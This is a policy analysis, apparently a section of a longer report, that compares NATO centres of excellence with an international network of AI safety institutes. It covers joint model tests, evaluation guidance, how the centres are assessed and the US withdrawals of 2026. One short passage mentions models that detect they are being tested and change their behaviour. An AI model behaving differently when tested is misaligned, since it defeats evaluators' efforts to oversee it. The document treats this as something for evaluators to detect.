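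The Tallinn centre helped build APEX. The Irish Examiner's *National Cyber Security Centre takes part in Apex exercise alongside Nato members* quotes the centre as saying that it worked on the exercise's special systems and strategic part, and supplied a scenario linked to Locked Shields. The article also reports that 180 experts from 37 organisations in 25 countries took part in one APEX exercise. Because South Korea faces North Korean hackers, it might have set up such an exercise anyway, but it clearly chose to build on the centre's model.

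How much the participants learn is uncertain. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, a thesis that measured learning at Locked Shields and at a smaller exercise for attackers, notes that evidence of what people learn from such exercises is often anecdotal. Max Smeets, who studies military cyber operations, reports that early versions of Locked Shields gave teams extra points for helping one another, but the organisers could not measure cooperation well or reconcile it with a competition that one team has to win.

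### The Helsinki centre's concepts

The EU was already using the term "hybrid threats" when it called for the Helsinki centre in April 2016, and the centre has since made the idea more precise. With the European Commission's research service, it developed a model that sorts hybrid threats into 13 domains, including infrastructure, the economy, law and culture. The two released a public version in 2021. When ministries use the same list, an interior ministry can check whether it has overlooked something that a finance ministry is worried about.

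The centre spreads these concepts through exercises, training and its three networks, which average fewer than 90 members per participating state. These may be the right people to reach, because a few officials often draft a country's policy on a subject like this.

Membership figures do not show whether anyone changed a procedure. The EU's use of the centre's concepts is weak evidence of its influence, because the Commission helped to write them. The close connection is still an advantage, because EU and NATO staff who attend the Steering Board hear about new work early and can pass it on to the people who write policy.

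### The Network's joint tests

The Network has run three joint tests, in which several institutes try the same evaluations and compare their methods. The Korea AI Safety Institute has summarised the first two, both of which used models that anyone can download.

| Date | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages | Testing in several languages is feasible, but institutes need to align their methods |
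| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, on harmful answers and cyber abilities, in ten languages | Grading involves subjective judgement, translations are imperfect, and automated grading has limits |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security | The institutes studied how to run such tests more than how well the models did |

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the February 2025 test to find out whether results change with the language of the test and how AI graders compare with human ones, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Such tests can be hard to grade. If a model answers a dangerous question in Malay with a warning followed by half of the instructions, one grader may call this a refusal and another a harmful answer. If the translator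 has softened the question, both may be grading the answer to a different question from the original.

UK AISI lists participants from nine of the Network's ten members in the July 2025 test, all except the United States. A few institutes did much of the work. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of only three members to run the cyber evaluations.

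Besides settings and scoring rules, the way a company hosts a model can change its results. The host may run a compressed version of the model or limit how much text it can read at once. The way the host's computers batch requests can also make the model give different answers to the same question, even when its settings are meant to remove all randomness.

Chance also affects the scores. Suppose two institutes each draw 100 questions at random from the same large pool, and the model would answer half of the pool correctly. Their scores will differ by more than seven percentage points about a third of the time, even if both institutes test the model in the same way.

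The joint tests exposed problems that an institute working alone might have missed, and the member institutes used what they learned when writing common guidance.

### What the first guidance settles

The guidance in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only existing tests whose answers a program or another AI model can grade.

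The members ask evaluators to define a test's purpose and keep records, and they also agree on how to compare models fairly. Evaluators should grade every model by the same criteria. If the aim is to find the most that each model can do, they can word the questions differently for each one, because a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. They should also check a sample of the AI grader's marks against human judgement and report how uncertain the results are.

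One of the members' most specific recommendations covers adjusting prompts and settings to bring out a model's full ability. As a rule of thumb, they suggest dividing the questions into three separate groups: two to five for early experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the test and 20–30% for the final score. With 500 questions, an evaluator might use five, 370 and 125. An evaluator who adjusts a test on the same questions that produce the final score will tend to overstate the model's ability. The members call this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

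They also ask evaluators to look for cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, and for signs that a model has detected the test and changed its behaviour. If the scores differ greatly from those the developer published, the evaluator should find out why, because the model may be running in a degraded form.

The members have not agreed whether a cheaper version of a test that uses less computing still counts as good practice, or what evaluators with little money should do first. According to UK AISI, France's institute answers the second question by recommending that evaluators start with the decision the test will inform and run light tests before expensive ones. There is also no reliable way to measure whether a model has recognised a test without mentioning it.

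The members also chose to leave out AI agents, tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people do harm. They give no advice on interpreting results. A minister therefore can't learn from the guidance whether a model is too dangerous to release, though following its advice should make test scores more reliable.

No government appears to have changed a rule, a contract or a decision about a model because of the guidance. The clearest official uptake so far is by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which published the guidance on 24 July in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), for organisations that assess AI for governments and businesses. Australia's institute had helped to write the guidance, so this is a contributor distributing its own work. The guidance is only about five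 months old, and the Tallinn experts waited much longer for states to respond.

### The spread of testing software

Britain's institute released its testing software, Inspect, as free open-source code in May 2024. The institutes used it in the joint tests alongside Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore, and the Network's guidance gives both as examples of software that evaluators can use. Outside government, METR and Apollo Research have also adopted Inspect.

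Software can change what people do more directly than a document can. A tester who runs a test in Inspect uses its methods for recording answers, handling errors and calculating scores, unless they deliberately change them. For instance, the guidance asks evaluators to keep full records of every run, and Inspect does much of this automatically. No ministry has to approve its use, and another institute with the same software can repeat the test with little extra work.

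If several institutes use the same tool and its scoring has a fault, they may all publish the same wrong result and take their agreement as confirmation. Using two tools for important tests would help to catch such faults, and two already exist. Reliance on Britain is a smaller concern, because the code is open source and anyone can copy and maintain it if the British institute stops doing so.

### When unofficial work changes what states do

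The Tallinn Manual had its clearest effect once governments were writing legal positions anyway. After the cyber attacks of the 2010s, governments could stay silent on the law, and most did. As other states published their views and talks continued at the United Nations, more foreign ministries needed to write a position, and the manual gave them a list of questions and draft answers. The Network's guidance will probably not have a comparable effect until governments have a similar need for it.

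The EU may offer a route to this kind of influence. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of its code of practice have to run valid and reproducible evaluations, a requirement that members of the international network of AI safety institutes mention in their guidance. If the EU's AI Office accepted tests that follow the guidance as one way to meet the requirement, work by technical staff from the network's ten members would affect companies' legal position without a new treaty.

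Unofficial work also spreads more easily when states can use it without giving much up. States could adopt the manual's vocabulary without restricting themselves, but some of its rules would have limited their own operations. The Network's guidance currently puts little constraint on governments because it does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly. Most institutes could probably agree to divide their test questions into three groups, but it would be much harder to agree that a particular score should delay a model's release.

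For that harder question, the Tallinn method may suit AI better than negotiation between institutes. One institute could host a group of independent experts to write down which model abilities should lead to which precautions and record their disagreements in a commentary. Officials from many countries, including some outside the Network, could comment but not vote, as could developers. Governments could then publish their own positions on the result, as states have done on cyber law.

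The Tallinn experts were restating law that already bound states, so a government that rejected a rule had to say what it thought the law was instead. Little comparable law exists for dangerous AI models, so governments could more easily ignore what experts concluded about them. AI experts would also have to work much faster. The two editions of the Tallinn Manual came out four years apart, while a list of dangerous abilities in AI models might need revision every year.

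The institutes could also borrow from Locked Shields by running a yearly exercise. Each member would receive an invented warning about an unreleased model and have two days to decide whom to tell, what to ask of the developer and what to say in public. Lawyers, press officers and the national cyber agency would need to take part as well as the testers. Companies would not have to share any secrets, and members could find out-of-date telephone numbers before a real warning came.

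Any document that calls for delays or restrictions is likely to meet the most resistance from governments whose companies it would affect. Britain and the United States, the two allies most reluctant to accept limits on their own cyber operations, are also home to some of the most important AI developers. The experts should expect objections from both governments and record them in the commentary, where smaller states can judge the arguments for themselves.

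## Evaluating a centre

NATO reassesses each accredited centre about every three years to check that it still meets the conditions for accreditation. That is a narrower question than whether armed forces act differently because of the centre's work. Few outsiders have studied this wider effect, and governments have no agreed way to study whether AI safety institutes have a similar one.

### The periodic assessment

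The branch of Allied Command Transformation that coordinates the centres also assesses them. A centre first describes its work in a questionnaire, which can take months to complete. A small team from the command then visits, usually for two or three days, to interview staff and review the answers. According to *The Centre Has Been Assessed*, published by the NATO Counter Intelligence Centre of Excellence, the team checks the centre's products and services against NATO's standards and procedures, and the command reports the result to the Military Committee.

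The visits seem to have changed little over the years. In February 2011 two officials spent two days at the Czech-hosted centre for defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where they talked to staff, partly to test their English, and looked at the security measures (JCBRN Defence COE, *Main events 2011*, 2011). A similar visit to the maritime geography and weather centre in November 2024 took three days, and one of the visitors was a specialist in setting up and accrediting centres (Maritime GEOMETOC COE, *COE Periodic Assessment conducted by NATO HQ SACT*, 2024). During the pandemic, the command assessed the military police centre online (NATO Military Police Centre of Excellence, *Periodic Assessment*, 2021).

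With 30 centres, a three-year cycle requires about ten assessments a year. The command completed eleven in 2024, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2025 Catalogue* (2025), and eleven more in 2025. Some centres have waited longer than three years. NATO C2COE (2021) reported a visit in the summer of 2021, four years after the previous one.

The current criteria, dated June 2022, cover first accreditation, periodic assessment and re-accreditation, and still divide conditions into mandatory and highly desirable. The command's public summaries do not list the conditions, so the best public guide is still Roberts's 2014 description of the seven mandatory ones, which include credible experts and proper protection of classified material. Of those seven, only the duty to support NATO's transformation comes close to a test of whether a centre's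 work has any effect.

A replacement for the 2022 criteria has been in preparation since 2025, when the Military Committee had the policy on centres reviewed. The new text combines the policy and the assessment criteria in one document. At the start of 2026 the allies had not fully agreed on it, and it still needed approval from the Military Committee and then the North Atlantic Council. The 2022 criteria apply until both approve it.

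### What happens to a centre that fails

No centre appears to have lost its accreditation by failing an assessment. The naval centre in Norfolk is closing because its host gave up that role. The results centres announce are all favourable. The command and control centre in Utrecht reported its third positive assessment in 2021, and Trúchly reports in *Periodic Assessment Visit* that the assessors called the bomb disposal centre in Trenčín a valuable asset. But the centres write these announcements themselves, and one that did badly would have little reason to publish the result.

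The command's public summaries don't cover what happens when a centre fails either. Since the Council grants accreditation, presumably the Council would also have to withdraw it. The Council decides by consensus and the failing centre's host is a member, so the host could in principle block the withdrawal. A centre that lost accreditation would still exist, because states own it, but it would lose its standing as NATO's adviser and perhaps its international status.

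Problems are therefore more likely to be fixed quietly. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the visits as a way to learn about each centre's challenges and limitations, which suggests that assessors hear about problems. But a state deciding whether to join a centre cannot learn from a published pass what those problems were.

NATO uses a stricter design for training. The command separately accredits the quality of a centre's education and training, and this accreditation expires. The stability policing centre in Vicenza's was due to expire on 19 November 2024. After a two-day visit that October, the centre again qualified for "unconditional accreditation", according to NATO SP COE. The word "unconditional" suggests that there is also a conditional grade, which would let assessors demand improvements without closing a course. An AI scheme should copy both features, because an expiry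 date means the body that wants to keep its status has to act, and assessors might actually use a middle grade.

### What the published totals measure

The command's main evidence for the centres' value is a set of totals, which hardly changed between its last two catalogues.

| | 2025 catalogue | 2026 catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| People trained in a year | Almost 20,000 | Nearly 20,000 |
| NATO-approved courses | 150 | Over 150 |
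| Allied publications with a centre as custodian | 42 | 42 |
| Concept and experiment projects | More than 300 | Over 300 |

The number of publications could stay the same, because custodians keep a text for years. The other totals are round numbers, and the command does not publish the counts behind them, so readers cannot tell whether the work was that steady or somebody reused the previous year's estimates.

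It is also unclear whether the nearly 20,000 trainees include the 8,000 or so people the Tallinn centre taught online in 2025. If they do, one centre's online courses account for some 40% of the total. If they don't, the centres together reach many more people than the command claims. The total may also count someone who took a two-hour online course the same as someone who spent two weeks in a classroom.

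Even exact counts would only show activity. If 130 officers take a course on evidence collection, the trainee total is the same whether or not they already knew the material. The course has an effect if some of them later collect evidence properly when they would otherwise have spoiled it. To find out, the centre would have to test the officers before and after the course, ask their commanders about their work six months later, and compare them with officers who did not attend.

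The project total has the same weakness. It counts every project equally, whether or not anyone used the result. In the 2025 catalogue the command called the 300 projects "self-generated", so the centres seem to have chosen many of them without a request from a NATO headquarters. Some of the projects are clearly useful in principle. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-accredited Centres of Excellence Bring Expertise to NATO Headquarters* (2026) describes one of them, ALEXO, a planning tool for refuelling aircraft in flight, which the Lyon centre built to replace manual work. The command could show ALEXO's effect by publishing how many headquarters use it and how much planning time it saves, but it gives neither figure.

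At a NATO event for the centres in May 2026, Burcu San, the alliance's acting assistant secretary general for operations, called the benefits "concrete and measurable", according to NATO. San then asked how to make the centres' contributions more effective. That question would be hard to answer without measuring effects, since a centre could raise every total in the table by running shorter courses and splitting its projects in two.

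### The assessors' mixed motives

The branch that assesses the centres also helps to found them, publishes the catalogue, organises their fair at NATO headquarters and works to raise their profile. It also led the review of the criteria for assessing them. Cowan (2025), in *NATO Centres of Excellence trying to adapt to turbulent times*, quotes an official at the command who calls its relationship with the centres "symbiotic".

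That description is probably accurate. The command gets experts it does not have to pay for, and the centres get a NATO label and a route to NATO's headquarters. If a centre failed its assessment, the command would lose free work, the host government would be offended, and the branch that recommended the centre would look bad. These incentives can affect even honest assessors, who may give a familiar centre the benefit of the doubt.

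The procedure allows this. Assessors complete the central document together with the centre they are assessing. NATO SFA COE reports that its self-assessment was "discussed and approved in a plenary session" during the visit. C-IED COE, the centre in Spain for countering improvised explosive devices, reports that at the end of a visit the team told its hosts it intended to send a favourable report.

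Friendly assessors know the subject, and a director is more likely to admit to them that half the posts are empty. Their assessments are therefore a reasonable way to help centres improve, but governments that want to know whether a centre is worth its cost also need an independent assessment.

### What independent reviewers have found

Independent reviews of the NATO centres are few and mostly narrow. The National Audit Office of Estonia examined the Tallinn centre's accounts for 2022 and 2023 and recommended improvements to its procurement, accounting and internal controls. The centre accepted the criticisms and promised changes. An audit like this can show whether a centre looks after its members' money, but it does not cover whether the Locked Shields exercise makes anyone better at defending a network.

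The German parliament's research service counted the vacant posts at the centre in Kiel. Legal scholars looked for the Tallinn Manual's influence in eleven cyber operations and found little clear acceptance of its rules. The thesis on learning at Locked Shields came closest to measuring an effect on participants. Each study covers one centre or one product, and none compares a centre's benefits with its costs.

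The most thorough evaluation of anything called a centre of excellence is the European Court of Auditors' *The EU Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Centres of Excellence* (2018). It covers an EU programme, separate from NATO's centres, that helps countries outside the EU prepare for these dangers. The programme had a budget of €130 million for 2014 to 2020 and worked through eight regional offices and projects in 58 partner countries. The auditors visited three of the countries, interviewed officials and people the projects were meant to help, and sent surveys to all eight regional offices and a sample of others involved.

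The evaluators found that the projects had delivered some or all of their planned outputs, and that partner countries especially valued the practical exercises. But the evaluators could not assess the results, because the programme had no clear objectives and nobody had defined what improvement would look like or collected the data to detect it.

The existing evaluations were of little help. All were desk studies, and a third remained incomplete because project files were missing. The final evaluations came out on average 19 months after the projects' final reports. The mid-term ones were ready only when the projects were nearly over, often too late to act on their recommendations. Poor records also wasted money, because new projects repeated introductory courses without reusing the existing material.

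The auditors still concluded that the programme had helped to reduce the threat, which seems stronger than their evidence allows. They had seen only intermediate changes, such as new national teams and, in Zambia, a revised law that led to a counter-terrorism centre. These changes are worth having and are more informative than a count of trainees, but they do not prove that the risk fell.

The audit usefully followed up an earlier one. Of six recommendations from 2014, the EU's institutions had fully carried out three, partly carried out two and ignored one, which was to concentrate the money where the risks to the EU were greatest. No comparable public audit has covered all the NATO centres.

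### The American verdict of 2026

The Helsinki centre received a much harsher judgement in January 2026, when the US government announced that it was leaving. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, described the organisations concerned as "redundant in their scope, mismanaged, unnecessary, wasteful, poorly run", according to SC Media UK's *US Pulls Out of Global Cyber Cooperation*. Rubio also said that groups with their own agendas had captured them. The announcement covered 66 international bodies and agreements, and the quoted criticisms include no figures and no particular failing at Helsinki.

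Some of the charges could be tested. Comparing the Helsinki centre's programme with Riga's would show whether they are redundant, and the charge has some basis because their work on hostile influence overlaps. An audit like the Estonian one would show any mismanagement. Waste is harder to argue, since the average participant's fee of about €71,000 a year is small relative to the American budget.

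The centre's defenders did no better at showing its effect. Most of those whom SC Media UK quotes work for cyber security companies. Stew Parkin of Assured Data Protection argued that such forums let countries agree on rules, build trust and rehearse large incidents. Ruth Wandhöfer of Blackwired said the Helsinki centre and another of the bodies were crucial for sharing intelligence on threats and coordinating responses. Neither named an attack that the centre had helped to stop or a response it had sped up. Their claims are plausible, particularly about rehearsals, which are part of the centre's known work. But after more than eight years, its supporters had no published measure of its effect to cite when a government called it useless.

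### How governments judge AI institutes now

AI institutes could face the same argument. Britain's institute reports its achievements mainly through its own publications and the annual report of its ministry, DSIT. National auditors check the ministry's accounts and a parliamentary committee can question its ministers, but neither routinely repeats a test or asks a developer what it did with a finding. Congress judges the American centre largely through the bill to write it into law and through yearly budget votes, which reflect many things besides the quality of the centre's tests.

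Outside critics fill part of the gap. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the British institute highly effective. They cite its success in recruiting, the dozens of vulnerabilities it has found in advanced models before release, and the adoption of its testing software by other bodies, including several national institutes.

The spread of the software is good evidence because other testers use it by choice. The vulnerabilities are more specific than a total of courses, but they are weaker evidence than the software's spread because a developer may have fixed all, some or none of them. The same critics report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, and that the testers regained access after 17 days. The yearly count of vulnerabilities could rise even if the institute had missed an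 important model during that time.

### A scorecard for AI institutes

An institute could publish five figures a year. The table defines them and gives an entry for an invented institute in 2027.

| Measure | What counts | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | A developer or government confirms that it changed a decision because of a finding | 5 of 24 findings |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | The institute repeats the attack after the repair, and the attack fails | 18 of 30 reported |
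| Results reproduced | A second institute picks results at random, repeats the tests and gets a similar answer | 6 of 10 picked |
| Time from finding to recipient | Days between confirming a finding and delivering it | Median 2 days to developers and 16 to other governments; slowest 71 |
| Use by members with no institute | A country without its own testers uses a result or tool for a specific purpose | 2 of 6 countries |

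For the first figure, the institute asks every recipient after 60 days what it did with the finding and whether it would have done the same anyway. In this example, 17 of the 24 recipients replied. Nine had changed something, but four of those had already planned to, which leaves five. The institute counts the seven that didn't reply as unchanged, which gives it a reason to follow up with them.

The developers said they had fixed 24 of the 30 vulnerabilities (80%). When the institute repeated its attacks, only 18 of the repairs held (60% of the 30). The six that failed are probably the most useful result on the card, because they show the developers which repairs to do again.

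The second institute could not attempt two of the ten results picked for repetition because the developer refused it access. Its results agreed with the originals in six of the other eight cases. The card should show refusals and disagreements separately, since only disagreements cast doubt on the testing. The institutes also have to agree beforehand how close two scores must be to count as matching, because chance alone can make them differ.

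The slowest finding took 71 days, having waited for officials to review its classification. The card lists the slowest time as well as the median because the median alone would not show such delays. Findings took a median of 16 days to reach other governments, which is longer than the one-week target suggested earlier for warnings about serious findings, and the institute would have to explain why.

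Two of the six countries without testers used the institute's work, one to choose software for its tax office and the other to warn hospitals about a flaw. The institute should ask the remaining four why they did not. They may have had no need, or the reports may have required knowledge that nobody there had.

One finding can appear in several rows of the card. Suppose the testers confirm on 4 March that a simple trick makes a model write working malware. They tell the developer on 5 March and other governments on 11 March, so the card records delays of one day and seven days. The developer postpones the release by two weeks, confirms that it would not otherwise have done so, and repairs the flaw. The institute repeats the attack on 27 March and it fails. The card also counts one changed decision and one fixed vulnerability. If the second institute later picks this result, it will need access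 to the earlier version of the model, so the developer has to keep a copy.

These figures can still be misleading. Finding a model safe provides valuable reassurance but may not change any decision. Developers may also fix problems before an expected test, and the card does not count those fixes. An institute could improve its percentages by reporting only easy findings, so it should also publish how many models it tested and how many important ones it did not examine.

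Some of the underlying cases will be secret, so auditors with security clearances could compare a sample of them with the institute's records, contact the recipients and publish only whether the totals are right. If the institute has several member states, the auditors should preferably come from a country other than the host.

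## When a major member leaves

The United States left the Helsinki centre in 2026 without giving a reason specific to the centre's work, so better evidence of results might not have kept it there. Founders of a shared body should assume that a major member may leave for reasons they cannot influence, and agree beforehand what happens to its money, posts and secrets.

### The rules on leaving

A sponsor of a NATO-accredited centre can leave by giving the other sponsors twelve months' written notice, as NATO C2COE explains. Under section 16 of the Riga memorandum on Likumi.lv, the remaining members then decide which unfinished projects to continue, shrink or cancel. They can take over the departing member's posts and costs, and if nobody does, they must try to cut spending as quickly as possible. Since the members usually approve work a year ahead, most current projects should finish within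 the notice period.

A departing member pays its full share until the end of the financial year in which its notice period ends. A state that gave notice on 7 January 2026 would therefore pay until 31 December 2027, while one that gave notice on 30 December 2025 could stop a year earlier. A departing member also remains liable for debts from its time as a member, unless the others agree to take them over. Section 16 offers no refund for equipment, and the members divide the value of jointly bought equipment only if the centre closes.

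Any state except Latvia can suspend its membership instead, also with twelve months' notice. A suspended state stops paying, sending staff and voting, and the others may reassign its posts. It can return simply by writing to the other members, although the steering committee may then have to find it a post.

The Helsinki centre's rules are looser. A departing state only has to try to give three months' notice, and the members may close the centre if fewer than four states remain or Finland leaves. The Riga centre's memorandum ends automatically if Latvia withdraws.

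### The American departures of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, including Hybrid CoE in Helsinki. The centre announced that it had received the notification. Its director, Teija Tiilikainen, called the decision regrettable and said the centre was clarifying the practical consequences with Washington. She hoped that cooperation would continue in another form.

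Two weeks later, news organisations reported that the United States would cut about 200 posts in NATO bodies, but they differed on which bodies. *US to cut roughly 200 NATO positions, sources say* (Slattery, Landay and Pamuk, Reuters, 2026) named an intelligence centre in Britain, a special operations headquarters in Brussels and a naval headquarters in Portugal. The cut would remove roughly half of the 400 or so Americans working in the affected bodies. *Pentagon moves to cut U.S. participation in some NATO advisory groups* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reported that the cuts would fall mostly on the 30 centres of excellence. Both reports relied on anonymous officials, and Reuters could not get a full list.

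They agreed that the Pentagon would mostly leave posts empty as officers' postings ended. One official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this could take years. Two officials said American participation in the centres would not end altogether.

A state that stops sending officers can formally remain a member for longer than one that gives notice. Suppose the last American officer left a centre with Riga's rules in August 2026 and nobody replaced them. The United States would lose its vote after August 2027 and its membership after August 2028, and it would owe its contribution for the empty posts throughout. If it instead gave formal notice in August 2026, its membership would end a year earlier.

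Defence24's commentary *The U.S. is sharply reducing its presence in NATO*, published about a month before NATO's July summit, stated that Washington had first meant to leave every centre but then decided to leave about a dozen. It named two of these, the counter-terrorism centre in Ankara and the energy security centre in Vilnius.

The claim about Ankara and Vilnius is plausible, but neither centre's public account of its work in 2026 confirms it. The Vilnius steering committee reviewed its programme, budget and legal affairs on 20 and 21 April, and NATO ENSEC COE's (2026) summary does not mention an American exit. NATO ENSEC COE also reported a working visit by American officers in February. The Ankara steering committee met on 11 June, and COE-DAT's activity list up to September has no entry on a departure. This is weak evidence against the claim, since centres have little reason to publicise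 a loss. If the United States gave notice in the spring, it would still be a member of both centres today.

The Norfolk naval centre is the clearest case among the accredited centres, because the United States was its host and the centre is closing.

### Reasons and objections

Washington's charges against the 66 bodies were general. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* suggests that the Helsinki centre became a target because it worked on disinformation and election interference, since the administration had already closed or frozen American programmes on both. A former president of another body on the list wrote the article and admits that this explanation is partly speculation.

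The cuts to NATO posts seem to have a different motive. Reuters' sources gave no reason for them, but the administration wants to move military resources to the Western Hemisphere and have Europe take over more of its own defence. In February Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, credited the allies with spending more and told them to turn the money into lasting results, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). A NATO official told Reuters that changes in American staffing were not unusual.

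Critics mainly object to the loss of expertise. Lauren Speranza, a Pentagon official under President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that withdrawing Americans with operational experience would cause "a bit of a brain drain". Just Security expects the Helsinki centre to suffer from the loss of American intelligence as well.

ITIF's *America's Cyber Withdrawal Needs a Replacement*, from a Washington think tank, accepts that a government may leave bodies that no longer serve it, but argues that the United States should replace the work they did. It suggests small coalitions modelled on the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, or new groups within the G7. The need for a replacement is a fair test of the official reasoning, because if the Helsinki centre duplicated other work, the United States should be able to name the body that now does that work for it.

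### The effects so far

The Helsinki centre has probably lost little money. The average fee is about €70,000, or 1.4% of its core budget, though the American fee may have been higher. The centre can't recruit a replacement, because only EU and NATO members can join and all the others already take part. It has not published any measure of the intelligence or expertise it lost.

Teaching has continued at COE-DAT in Ankara. Its *COE DAT QA Policy* describes a centre with 61 posts and staff from seven nations, so it could probably operate without the United States. Four courses that ran in both 2025 and 2026 had 52 lecturers in the first year and 51 in the second. Student numbers fell from 218 to 181, but two of the courses grew, and nothing links the fall to American decisions. If American posts are emptying gradually, most of the effect would not show yet.

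No ally has publicly taken over a block of American posts. Italy and Albania were applying to join the Ankara centre in February 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *NATO counterterrorism center in Türkiye shares expertise with alliance* (2025), but that was almost a year before the cuts, so they were not applying to replace anyone.

### The American AI institute's new mandate

The American AI institute stayed in the Network, but its purpose changed. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it AI companies' main government contact for voluntary testing. Its testing was to focus on risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to defend American companies against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

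The last of these tasks could conflict with membership of the Network. Canada could see a common standard for testing dangerous abilities as useful science, while the American government could see it as a foreign burden if the EU used it to enforce its AI Act. The same institute would have to both help write the standard and guard against its effects.

The conflict has so far been mostly theoretical. The United States gave up the chair and did not take part in the July 2025 joint test of AI agents, but NIST published the agreed evaluation practices in February 2026, and the American centre is still a member. Its work on cyber and weapons risks overlaps with what most members want to measure.

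Exit clauses do not cover a member that stays but changes its aims. In a centre that decides by consensus, such a member could do more damage than one that left, because it could block the others' work. The Network avoids most of this danger by letting members choose their projects.

### What the Network would lose

The United States matters to the Network because most of the leading developers are American, and Britain matters because it has the largest team of testers and coordinates the members.

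| What the Network relies on | If the United States left | If Britain left |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | No immediate change | The members would need a new coordinator |
| Testers | Loss of a small team | Loss of over 100 technical staff |
| Unreleased models | Loss of the institute closest to the developers; British access at greater risk | Loss of the main route outside the United States |
| Testing software | Little change | Inspect stays free to copy, but its main developers would be gone |
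| Common guidance | Less weight with American companies | Loss of a major contributor |

A British exit would disrupt the Network's daily work more. Another institute could take over the calendar and the drafting within weeks, but none could quickly replace the testers.

If the United States left the Network, most of the harm would come through the AI companies, because Britain's institute can test unreleased models only with their consent. The United States was a member in September 2026, when a White House request kept new models from the British testers for 17 days. Membership therefore did not protect British access, and an American exit would not automatically end it. But after leaving, the American government would have less reason to care how such a request affected the remaining members.

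If both left, eight members would remain. They could still test any model that the public can download, the kind the first two joint tests relied on. Their strongest route to a closed model before release would be the EU's AI Office, which has the legal power to demand information from developers. The Office might not be able to share that information with Japan or Kenya.

### Testing the remedies

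The Network's mission statement has no notice period, so a member can leave immediately. Twelve months' notice would give the others time to reassign projects and, if they had a common budget, to adjust it. Suppose the members had created a €5 million secretariat, with the host paying half and the other nine paying about €278,000 each. If one of the nine left, the remaining eight would each owe €312,500. If the host left, the secretariat would lose half its budget, so the host should give longer notice, perhaps two years.

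A notice period would do much less to protect access to models. A company could stop cooperating on the day a member announced its withdrawal, and a year is long enough for several generations of models to be released. The members also could not enforce the notice period unless they made it legally binding, which few governments seem ready to do.

At least two institutes in different countries should hold everything needed to repeat each important joint test, including the questions, translations, grading instructions and records of past runs. Storage costs little, and the copies would preserve most of the Network's technical work if any one member left. Open-source software already has this protection.

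A second copy of the test questions makes a leak more likely. Developers could train their models on leaked questions, which would make later scores meaningless, and questions on weapons could help an attacker. The second copy should therefore go to an institute that already runs the same kind of test. No backup can include unreleased models, because the developers own them. Institutes could ask developers to accept a clause that transfers an access contract to another named institute, but a company that trusts the British testers might refuse access to testers it has never met.

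Riga's rule is useful because it lets members reassign a post without rewriting the memorandum. In the hypothetical centre described earlier, 40 posts shared a budget of €2 million, or €50,000 each. If a state with eight posts left, the cost per post would rise to €62,500, or to about €57,000 if other states took over three of the eight. If the budget also included €20 million of computing, the departure would raise the cost per post from €550,000 to €687,500 with no posts taken over. Some of the smaller members might then leave too.

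When a major member leaves, its money is easier to replace than its staff. Another government can agree to fill a post and still have nobody able to do the job, particularly if the job is testing advanced models. This is another reason for a joint centre to hire its testers directly, since they could then stay if their home country left. The Network has no posts to reassign, but it could name a deputy coordinator now and give each joint project a second lead from another country.

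An AI body should copy the centres' rule that members keep protecting information after they leave. The rule would be strongest where another binding agreement supports it. The United States, for example, remains bound by the allies' security agreement because it is still in NATO. The Network has no such agreement, so its members should add a rule that a departing member returns or destroys sensitive material within, say, 60 days and confirms this in writing. The departing member's staff would still remember what they learned, so members should share detailed methods only with institutes that need them.

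A secrecy clause also does not keep new information flowing. If the United States left and British testers found a dangerous ability in an American model, the two governments would still need to talk. The Network could keep sending urgent warnings to former members if they promised to keep them confidential.

The suspension clause may be the most useful one to copy from Riga, because a new government may want to return to a body that its predecessor disliked. With such a clause, a member of an AI institute could stop paying and voting for two years, then come back by sending a letter, without renegotiating its membership. The other members would need the right to reassign its tasks in the meantime, and they should make it wait until the next budget year to vote on spending.
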